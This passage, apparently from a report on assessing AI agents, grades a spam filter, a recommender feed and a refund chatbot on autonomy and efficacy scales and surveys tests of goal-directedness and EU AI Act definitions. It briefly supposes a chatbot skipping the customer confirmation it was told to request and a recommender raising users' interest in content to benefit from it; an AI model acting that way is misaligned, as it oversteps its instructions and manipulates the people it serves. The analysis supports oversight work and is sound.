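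|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single automated task; the principal directly oversees the others | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks |
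| 3 | Does most tasks alone, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Can do every human cognitive task |

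The fourth property, efficacy (E), is the system's ability to affect its environment. The grade depends on how much the system can change and where it acts. A system that only observes gets E.0. A system with a constrained impact on a simulated environment, such as a board game, gets E.1. The grade rises by one if the impact is intermediate and by two if it is comprehensive. It also rises by one if the environment is mediated, meaning the system affects the outside world only through people, and by two if the environment is physical. A system with comprehensive control of a physical environment therefore gets E.5.

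This arithmetic gives E.3 to three quite different combinations: complete control of a simulation, intermediate influence through people, and constrained action in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics that need refinement and suggest speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

Software that changes records directly doesn't fit any of the three environments well. An inbox is not a simulation, and a refund can reach a bank account without a person interpreting the chatbot's output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, received a grade of E.3 when it could use tools, because it acted mainly through people but could also act more directly on the world by calling other software. A chatbot that issues refunds can reasonably get the same grade.

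### The three systems on every scale

The grades below are for a filter that moves suspected spam to a folder without asking, a feed like X's, and the shop chatbot that Yao and colleagues tested, which must ask the customer to confirm a return. The "user" is the mailbox owner, the person reading the feed or the shop's customer.

| Scale | Spam filter | Recommender feed | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
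| Ten levels | 8: the user can find the moved message by opening the folder | 10 for leaving posts out, since nobody tells the reader which; 3 for what to read, since it offers a selection | 5: it submits the return after the customer agrees |
| Four functions | All high: it collects, scores, chooses and moves | All high for ranking; decision and action low for reading | Gathering medium, since it asks who the customer is; analysis high; decision medium, since the customer picks return or exchange; action high |
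| User's role | Level 5, observer: it never consults the user | Level 5 for ranking; level 1 for reading, since the reader chooses | Level 4, approver: it needs the customer's yes |
| Autonomy | A.1: one automated task | A.1: one automated task | A.3: it does most steps but needs input on the critical ones |
| Efficacy | E.2: constrained impact, through what people get to read | E.3: intermediate impact through people, since changes in whom they follow can last | E.3: few actions, but it changes orders directly |
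| Goal complexity | GC.1: one classification at a time | GC.2: one score, reached through many steps | GC.3: it identifies the customer, checks the order and then acts |
| Generality | G.1: one task | G.1: one task | G.2: related tasks in one shop |

The goal complexity grades are provisional, because they take for granted that each system pursues a goal, and a classifier may not.

The feed has two grades in several rows because it makes one decision and narrows the options for another. It decides which posts appear, and the reader has no say in this at the time. The reader then chooses what to read from those posts. Adding autoplay, which starts the next video after a countdown unless the viewer cancels it, would raise the second grade from level 3 to level 6 without any change to the ranking.

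The chatbot's grades depend on the customer's confirmation, which the shop's code doesn't enforce. If the model doesn't ask for it, the customer learns about the return only afterwards, which is level 7. The assessor should therefore record two grades, 5 for what the shop has instructed the chatbot to do and 7 for what the software allows. The difference shows how much the grade depends on the model following its instructions.

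For the shop, the chatbot is at level 8 even when it works as intended, because employees find out about a return only if they look at the records. The customer can confirm that the item and payment method are correct, but the shop can hardly expect the customer to object to a refund that is too generous.

### Why the filter gets both a high and a low grade

A spam filter's user is an observer, the highest of the five roles on the scale of user roles. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, however, the filter is only one step above no autonomy, because it performs a single automated task. Both grades follow from the definitions, though the first depends on counting the mailbox's owner as someone who has made a request. The role of observer is also an imperfect fit, because observers can't change what the system does next, whereas clicking "not spam" may. Approver fits even less well, because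 the filter never asks for approval.

Feng and colleagues grade how much the user takes part in the system's work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider how much of the principal's work the system has taken over. They adapted their levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars, where a level 1 car automates a single function and the driver does the rest. The whole job is clearly driving in that case, but a spam filter's job can be defined in more than one way. If it includes reading, answering and deleting mail, the user still does those tasks and the filter belongs at A.1. If it is only separating spam from other mail, the filter does all of it alone.

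Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples don't settle which reading is right. They graded AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, at A.3 for autonomy because it evaluates and carries out strategies without human oversight, although people start and end the games. They gave it G.1 for generality because it does nothing else. If playing Go doesn't count as "a single automated task", it's unclear why filtering spam should. An assessor who followed the AlphaGo example would give the filter at least A.3.

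This matters because researchers base advice on the grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that systems at A.1 may need only periodic review, since their actions are predictable and tightly constrained, while those at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, partly because errors can build up over many steps without anyone to correct them. A frozen filter's errors don't build up this way because it judges each message separately. But having only one task doesn't guarantee that a system is predictable. Gmail's treatment of campaign mail in 2020, for example, remained hard to explain even after an audit.

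Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which makes it possible to describe such a system without contradiction. By agency they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and they think a system with few tools has less of it. Their example is a system that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision. It has low agency and high autonomy. A spam filter is much like this, since it can take very few actions but takes them without human approval.

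### Profiles and single levels

A single number for each system would hide this. The four grades that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the tool-using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3) average 3.25, and those they gave a Waymo driverless car (A.4, E.4, GC.4, G.2) average 3.5. The averages are close, even though only the car can hit a person. Averaging also assumes that a step in generality is worth as much as a step in efficacy, which nothing shows.

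The separate grades also call for different precautions. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a system's autonomy affects how closely people should monitor it, and its efficacy affects how strict its safety requirements should be. More complex goals make it harder to check whether the system is doing what its owner wants. An assessor can check a filter's work one message at a time, but has to read a chatbot's whole conversation to know whether a refund was right. Generality affects how many kinds of situation the rules have to cover.

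A profile is also easier to update. If a shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, the shop knows to recheck efficacy first, even if the model and its instructions about asking permission stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, since new tools, memory or many more users can change a system's profile even when the underlying model doesn't change.

An overall level is still useful as a ceiling. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an independent body states the highest level at which a system may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to submit the system for testing, along with evidence, called an "autonomy case", that it stays at or below that level. A new tool or environment would require renewing the certificate. A company that buys a chatbot certified at level 4 would know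 that the chatbot is supposed to ask somebody before acting on consequential matters, even if the company can't inspect it.

Certificates could also help developers combine systems. Feng and colleagues point out that a group of only level 1 systems would stall, with each waiting for an operator, while a group of level 5 systems might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit them.

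Their proposed test for assigning a level measures how much supervision a system needs, whereas the definition of autonomy concerns how much it is designed to have. The tester sets a success threshold and runs the system without help. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5. If not, the tester gives it approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. Suppose the threshold is 95% and a filter sorts 90% of messages correctly by itself, but 96% when a person approves each move. The test puts the filter at level 4. Installed in a mailbox, it would still move messages without asking, and would make more mistakes than a better filter graded at level 5. An assessor should record both the supervision a system needs and the supervision it is designed to have, since the main concern is a system that needs more than it gets.

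### Grading by reading the code

An assessor with access to the code can grade some aspects of autonomy without running the system, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of the system doing damage during a test. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for language-model agents. They scored five attributes by reading the orchestration code, which passes text between the models, the tools and the user. Two of the attributes make up what they call impact, and the other three make up oversight.

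| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can write and run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit |
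| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Many of the scores come from settings. AutoGen has a parameter for human input that can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and another that limits the number of automatic replies. The reader looks up the values that the application's developers chose, or checks whether they kept the defaults.

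Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven got it for the lack of a human in the loop. None got the highest score for observability, since all of them kept at least some logs. Cihon and colleagues picked popular and otherwise significant open-source projects, so these figures don't represent agents in general. Most developers used the AutoGen framework's default settings consistently, but Composio overrode the default that runs code in a protective container. If this pattern holds more widely, the people who choose a framework's defaults strongly influence how autonomous other people's systems are.

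Cihon and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.67 for orchestration, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so the code relevant to actions may be in several places, even though actions sound like the easiest attribute to rate. For observability, the raters had trouble distinguishing logs that help developers from information that users can follow.

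Reading the code of the shop's chatbot would quickly reveal that the return tool works without a confirmation. A hundred test conversations might not reveal this if the chatbot asked for confirmation in each one. But the code can't show how often the model skips the confirmation, or whether customers read the details before they agree. Cihon and colleagues write that code inspection misses users' responses, feedback loops and behaviour that appears only in use, among other things. They also ask whether a system that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and answer that it may depend on which actions need approval.

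The same limits apply to the other two systems. Code can show that a filter moves mail without the user's approval, but not whether anyone opens the spam folder. The code X published shows how its feed combines predictions, but it doesn't show what people come to believe after a month of using the feed.

### The minimum that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a very low threshold for autonomy. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as excluding only systems that work solely with full manual involvement. Spam filters, recommender systems and chatbots therefore all meet the threshold, even a chatbot that only replies to input from a person.

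Inference is the main condition that separates AI systems from other software. The system must work out from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Commission counts both machine learning and reasoning from knowledge encoded by experts as ways of doing this. Its examples of AI systems include a spam filter trained on labelled mail.

The guidelines also describe four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output:

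- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions from people, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database search for last month's buyers and a sales dashboard that displays figures but doesn't recommend anything.
- Classical heuristics apply rules of thumb that don't come from data, as in a chess program that searches possible moves and scores the positions by a preset formula.
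- Simple prediction systems do no better than a basic statistical rule. One example estimates how long a support request will take from the average of past requests.
- Some systems use machine learning only to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, for instance in allocating satellite bandwidth. They adjust themselves to compute more efficiently, not to change how they make decisions.

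By these standards, a filter that moves every message with "free prize" in the subject line is probably not an AI system, and neither is a feed that sorts posts by date or a chatbot that offers a fixed menu. Yet the rule-based filter acts as independently of its user as one that has learned from a million emails. The law's boundary therefore depends much more on how a system produces its outputs than on how much it does alone.

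Some filters are hard to classify. A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled mail, as in the Commission's example, but it works by counting words, and the Commission treats many years of established use as a possible sign of basic data processing. The specific example should probably carry more weight. A filter that combines hundreds of hand-written rules is even harder to classify, because it resembles both an expert system, which the definition covers, and a set of fixed instructions, which it doesn't. The Commission says that each system needs its own assessment, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

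The guidelines are more useful for grading where they distinguish recommendations from decisions. A recommendation becomes a decision when it is applied automatically, with no human evaluating it first. For example, a news recommender produces recommendations when its proposals go to an editor, but the same model produces decisions if the publisher removes the editor.

The Commission expects that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition of an AI system will face no requirements under the Act, which concentrates on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a limited number of systems with transparency duties. If a system operates in a high-risk area with little human intervention, its provider should consider its level of autonomy when planning oversight.

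## Testing whether the system responds to the effects of its actions

The goal complexity grades were based on the assumption that a spam filter, a feed and a chatbot each pursue a goal. An assessor can test this by changing the effects of a system's outputs and checking whether the outputs change in response. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on percepts, much the same as an agent function.

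A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The rock still stops the water perfectly, so good results don't show that a system is goal-directed.

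### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. To find out where the arrows go, an experimenter intervenes, which means setting a variable from outside instead of waiting for it to take some value by itself.

Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so a sensible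 mouse goes right.

These arrows show which variables affect which, but not how. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a second one, its mechanism, which specifies how the first depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism for X is the chance of slipping, for U it is where the cheese usually is, and for D it is the mouse's policy.

Mechanisms can affect one another too. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that learns this will start going left, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. The mechanism for the ice also affects the mechanism of D, because if the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would do better to choose left to end up on the right.

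To change a mechanism, rather than a variable in one trial, the experimenter makes the same change in every trial. The experimenter then waits until the mouse has finished learning and records its policy. Carrying the mouse to the left-hand square in a single trial changes the variable X but teaches the mouse nothing about the ice.

### The discovery algorithm

The procedure for finding agents works on such a system as follows:

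1. List the variables and their mechanisms, with a way to measure and set each one. The mouse example has six.
2. Pick two of them, hold all the others fixed, and vary the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Do this for every ordered pair and every setting of the others.
3. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. Cut W's effects on whatever is directly downstream of it, vary W's mechanism again, and check that V's mechanism still responds. If it does, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something else.
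4. Now cut V's effects on whatever is directly downstream of V. Check that V's mechanism stops responding. If it does, V was responding because of what V could bring about.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility, the thing that the decision is for.
6. Group the decisions and utilities that such arrows connect. Each group is one agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy passes both checks. Getting the cheese has nothing downstream of it, and the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was if its choices no longer affected its position. The arrow from the ice's mechanism fails step 3 because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position had no effect on getting the cheese. The algorithm therefore labels the cheese as the mouse's goal and the mouse's position as a means.

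Even this six-variable example takes a lot of work. It has 30 ordered pairs of variables, and if each variable had only two values, each pair would need testing under up to 16 settings of the other four. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that need extra assumptions. In an online discussion, Kenton suggested merging variables when testing would take too much work. He expected that merging would not change whether the test finds an agent, but he had no results to show this.

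The algorithm has been proven to give the right answer only when every agent chooses a best policy after each change and does not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. When these conditions fail, the algorithm can make mistakes, such as merging a person and a robot into one agent because they share a goal.

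MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on "Discovering Agents", add a more basic objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which is that the definition doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. The mouse's situation can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. They also consider the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. An assessor can still use the algorithm's central experiment without drawing the whole graph.

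### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent by the causal definition, although Franklin and Graesser count it as one. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination as an agent.

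Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Once frozen, the trained policy generally isn't an agent, because it would keep choosing the same actions even if their effects changed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it reflects the fact that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

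This is useful to the owner of a frozen system, who can't rely on it to detect that circumstances have changed and must arrange for somebody to retrain or redesign it. But a system passes the test easily when it is assessed together with the process that created it. Even a doorstop would pass if assessed with its manufacturer, who would make a different shape for a different gap. An assessor who includes the creation process should record whether the system or that process adapted.

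### The test on a filter, a feed and a chatbot

The table lists one possible intervention for each system and what an assessor would probably observe. For the chatbot, the observation depends on the model.

| System | What the assessor changes | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen spam classifier | The mail program deletes suspected spam instead of moving it to a folder | The classifier gives the same test messages the same probabilities | Not an agent |
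| Recommender with nightly retraining | The platform turns off autoplay after true-crime videos, so that watching one does less to increase later interest | Rankings for the same inputs stay the same all day, but the share of true crime falls over several nights | The model alone is not an agent; the model with its retraining is |
| Refund chatbot | In a test copy of the shop, choosing "card" now pays a gift card and choosing "gift card" pays the card, and the tool's result states where the money went | For the customer's next refund, the chatbot chooses the option that now pays the card | An agent within that conversation |

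The classifier's engineers would probably respond to the first intervention by raising the threshold, since a false positive now destroys a message. Together, the classifier and its engineers would then be an agent, with the engineers doing the adapting.

A retrained spam filter is harder to judge, because it can adapt to new data without adapting to changes in the consequences of its actions. Suppose spammers start writing "agenda" in their messages, people label these messages as spam, and the next model catches them. In the fourth step of the algorithm, the assessor runs a copy of the filter that scores all the mail, but nobody uses its scores. If the copy trains on the same labelled messages, it learns about "agenda" just as well. The filter therefore adapts whether or not it affects the mailbox, so a clean inbox isn't its goal.

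The retraining process does respond to its own training score. If engineers reversed the labels, so that calling an advertisement spam counted as an error, the next model would reverse its predictions. If retraining counts as part of the filter, the filter is therefore an agent that pursues a good score on labelled mail. So when the labels are wrong, it will learn to reproduce the errors even if the inbox gets worse.

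The chatbot's model is frozen, but it can still adapt because the tool's result becomes part of its input. It makes more sense to test whether its policy changes over a stated period than whether its agent function changes. That function already specifies a response to every possible conversation, so it stays the same, and the mouse would also fail a test of its agent function if its brain followed fixed rules for learning. A chatbot without memory may pass the test within one conversation and then send money to a gift card again at the start of the next.

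A chatbot can also react to the words of a notice without understanding what the notice means for its actions. The assessor should therefore repeat the test with a result that mentions a new version of the tool but does not change the tool's effects. If the chatbot switches options in both cases, the switch is not evidence that it responds to consequences.

### Two recommenders that both adapt

The verdict on the nightly recommender does not distinguish ordinary retraining from learning that accounts for the system's own influence on users. In the true-crime feed described earlier, ordinary retraining settled at a true-crime share of 0.375, while a learner that accounted for its influence chose 0.5. Let b be the strength of that influence, so that interest in true crime is z = 0.3 + bs when it has a share s of the feed. The platform's payoff is still zs − s²/2.

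The same calculations as before now give s = 0.3/(1 − b) for retraining and s = 0.3/(1 − 2b) for the other learner.

| Strength of influence (b) | Share after retraining | Share chosen by the learner that counts its influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both learners adapt when the influence gets weaker, so both pass a test for adaptation alone, even though only the second raises users' interest to benefit from it.

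The algorithm's conditions on utility variables (steps 3 and 4) help a little. To check whether a learner values interest for its own sake, the assessor makes the payoff constant, so that neither interest nor the share affects it, and then varies the strength of influence. The learner that counts its influence stops responding, which shows that interest is only a means to the payoff. The retrained feed also stops responding if its engineers built it to recalculate the best share from the payoff every night. In that case, the algorithm draws the same graph for both learners, with the share as the decision and the payoff as the utility.

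If the engineers instead wrote code that sets the share equal to measured interest, the feed would keep following interest even when its share had no effect on anything. It would fail step 4, and changing the payoff wouldn't affect it either, so the algorithm would identify no agent. The conditions can therefore distinguish a system that pursues a payoff from one that only tracks data, but they can't distinguish between two systems that pursue the same payoff when only one takes its own influence into account.

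The proof doesn't help here either, because it assumes that agents choose the best available policy. A retrained feed that stays at 0.375 does worse than it would at 0.5, so it isn't using the best available policy.

A more careful intervention, which removes the influence but keeps interest at its current level, does separate the two. The retrained feed has a share of 0.375, where interest is also 0.375, so the assessor fixes interest at that level whatever the feed shows. The feed keeps the same share because it uses only measured interest, which hasn't changed. The other learner has a share of 0.5, where interest is 0.4. When the assessor fixes interest at 0.4, this learner cuts its share to 0.4, because raising the share no longer raises interest. It has responded to a change in the effects of its actions, even though the data at its old share were the same as before. Nobody can fix real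 people's interests like this, so the test needs simulated users, and its result is only as reliable as the simulation.

The same difficulty affects an example that Kenton and colleagues give in "Discovering Agents". Everitt and colleagues had proposed making recommenders safer by rewarding them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies commonly build such models from past clicks. A change in how recommendations affect people would then change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues say this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on people. But the feed that settles at 0.375 depends on its users' reactions in a similar way, through measured interest, and it doesn't exploit them. This kind of dependence is a good reason to investigate a recommender,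 but it doesn't establish that the recommender is steering anyone.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

Other tests leave the consequences alone and compare explanations of what the system already does. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

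P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + R)

G is the probability of the observed actions under the agent descriptions, averaged over the candidate goals and error rates. R is the same average over the device rules.

With two actions, a person can calculate G and R by hand. Suppose a mouse on a dry floor sees the cheese on the left in five trials and on the right in five others. The only candidate goal is getting the cheese. Let f(m, n) = m! n! / (m + n + 1)!. Then G is f(moves towards the cheese, moves away from it), counted over all ten trials. A device can have a separate rule for each position of the cheese, so R is f(moves left, moves right) for the five trials with the cheese on the left, multiplied by the same expression for the five with it on the right.

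| What the mouse does | G | R | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Goes towards it in 4 of 5 trials on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 0.65 |
| Always goes left | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |

The first mouse looks like an agent because one goal covers both positions of the cheese, while the device description needs two rules. If the cheese were always on the right, one rule would be enough, so G and R would be equal and the probability would stay at 0.5 however many times the mouse went right. This illustrates Kenton and colleagues' objection that when a system has very few possible behaviours, a goal can't describe them more briefly than a rule can. They also object that the method uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify a system that is perfect by accident, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

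Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the device description fit much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its moves more than 900 times as probable as the device description did. The method still classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the method classed it as an agent only if the agent description allowed for a change of goal. For random movement, the method gave the device description a probability of 0.92, though neither description predicted the movement well.

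A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it's too cold, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so they think there is a strong case for explaining it by goals. The frozen network would normally fail the causal definition, because it would presumably play the same moves if the rules changed so that the usual loser won. The two tests give different results because training has shaped the network's behaviour to suit a goal, but the network can't respond when the consequences of its moves change.

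### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned the comparison into a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. For a single decision with n options,

MEG = max over β of E[ln p_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n)]

Here E is the average over the system's own behaviour, and p_β models the choices of something that pursues the goal with competence β. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so choices are random at β = 0 and almost always the best available when β is very large. Trying every β allows for systems that pursue a goal badly. For several decisions, the score is the sum over all of them.

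For example, a mouse might go towards the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

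The same calculation works for a frozen spam classifier. If it puts 95% of spam and 95% of wanted mail in the right folder, its MEG for correct sorting is about 0.49. This score is high even though the classifier would never respond to a change in what the folders do. A filter that put 95% of messages in the wrong folder would also score 0.49, because MEG doesn't distinguish between maximising a utility and minimising it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

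They tested MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the system had to reach a goal beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they made its moves more random, the score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal while the system kept playing optimally:

| Goal squares in each direction | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
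|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column falls as the task gets easier, though it rises slightly at the end. They explain the general fall by arguing that many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weak evidence of trying. The last column stays high because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its route better. An auditor who tests only a vendor's announced goal may therefore underestimate how goal-directed a system's behaviour is.

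To search for unstated goals, MacDermott and colleagues choose some target variables and look for the utility function over them that best predicts the system's behaviour. One example is a recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. The search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound, which probably explains why the last column starts below the middle one.

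MEG could in principle distinguish the two true-crime learners. Only a share of 0.5 maximises the platform's actual payoff, so a feed that always chose 0.5 would get the highest possible score for that goal, and one that always chose 0.375 would get a lower one. But the assessor would need to know the payoff for every share, including those the platform has never tried.

The MEG score depends heavily on the choice of target. Any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, if "produce exactly these outputs" counts as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. For a refund chatbot, a better target is whether the money reached the right account. The score also covers only the situations that the system normally meets, so if a chatbot has handled only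 simple returns, its MEG is a poor guide to how it would behave when a return tool fails.

### Criticism and newer tests

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples seem weak. For example, they argue that if a grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so every mouse is equally directed towards it. But MEG gives every such mouse a score of zero, which is a reasonable way to show that there is no evidence of a goal. Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or not to be hungry, and its behaviour in one grid may fit all three.

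The paper also describes a case where a second mouse wants the same cheese. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. A spam filter presents the same problem because spammers respond to it. An assessor who computes the filter's MEG from last month's mail treats the spammers as part of a fixed environment, so the score may no longer be accurate once they change their wording.

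A low score can also mean that a system pursues a goal but lacks the ability to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a test by Everitt and colleagues that tries to distinguish lack of ability from lack of a goal. The tester measures what the system can do in controlled tasks, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares the system's actual behaviour with that. For example, a shop's chatbot may reliably find the cheaper of two chairs when a tester asks for nothing else. If it often fails to compare prices while handling an exchange, lack of ability is probably not the whole explanation.

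*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from inside the model. It begins with ordinary tests of capability, then changes the environment in controlled ways and sets tasks with several goals to see whether the goal-directed behaviour carries over. Changing the environment partly addresses the concern that a score applies only to familiar situations. The paper combines these results with probes, which are small models trained to detect what information a network's internal activity contains.

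### What an outside auditor may lack

| Test | What it requires | What an outsider often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal test | Changing what actions do, then giving the system time to adapt | Control over the mailbox, feed or tools, and access to retraining |
| Agents and devices | Records of inputs and actions, candidate goals, and the best action for each goal | Complete records, and a good enough model of the environment |
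| MEG | A candidate goal or target variables, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment | Permission to run other policies; watching the system isn't enough |
| Ability against actual behaviour | Separate tests of each ability that the task needs | A way to test the abilities one at a time |
| Probes | The model's internal activity | Access to the model |

An outsider can still control the consequences of a system's actions within their own account, but the result may be ambiguous. In the audit of political email, researchers moved campaign messages out of the spam folder, and Gmail then sent far fewer of them there. Moving the messages changed what happened after Gmail diverted them, but it also gave Gmail new labels to learn from. A filter would have changed in this way whether it aimed to keep messages where users wanted them or merely learned from labels.

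Auditors have more control over the effects of a chatbot that can only talk, because its messages take effect through the person reading them. An auditor posing as a customer can report that the suggested fix made the fault worse, and check whether the next suggestion changes. In another conversation, the auditor can describe the same fault but report that the fix worked. This tests only how the chatbot responds within a conversation. Testing whether such reports change its behaviour in later conversations would require access to its memory or training.

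## Deciding whether the system counts as an agent

Passing the causal test doesn't settle whether a system is an agent, because many definitions require something else. People who disagree about which definition to apply may expect the system to behave differently, or they may only be using the word "agent" differently. An assessor can find out which by asking each side what the system would do in an untested situation. If both sides give the same answer, they disagree only about the word.

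### Goals of the system's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed an influential philosophical definition of agency in 2009. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, set it out as four conditions, all of which an agent must meet:

- Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- Source of action: the system produces its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall.
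- Normativity: goals or norms regulate how the system deals with its environment.
- Adaptivity: the system steers what happens to it in the light of those goals.

A spam filter is more like an agent than a passive object. It does nothing until a message arrives, but the folder it chooses depends on its own parameters as well as the message. The same is true of a recommender system choosing posts and a chatbot choosing its next step.

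The condition about norms is harder to apply, because it matters whose norms they are. People labelled the mail that the filter learned from, X chose the weights in its feed, and the shop wrote the chatbot's refund policy. If an agent's norms must be its own, none of the three systems is an agent. One argument for this stricter reading is that an animal that stops eating dies, whatever anyone thinks of its behaviour, whereas a filter that lets all spam through fails only by its users' standards and keeps running until somebody replaces it.

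However, employees pursue goals that their employers set, and they are still considered agents. Franklin and Graesser also accept goals that a programmer designed in. But employees have goals outside work too, so the comparison doesn't show that goals set by someone else are enough for agency.

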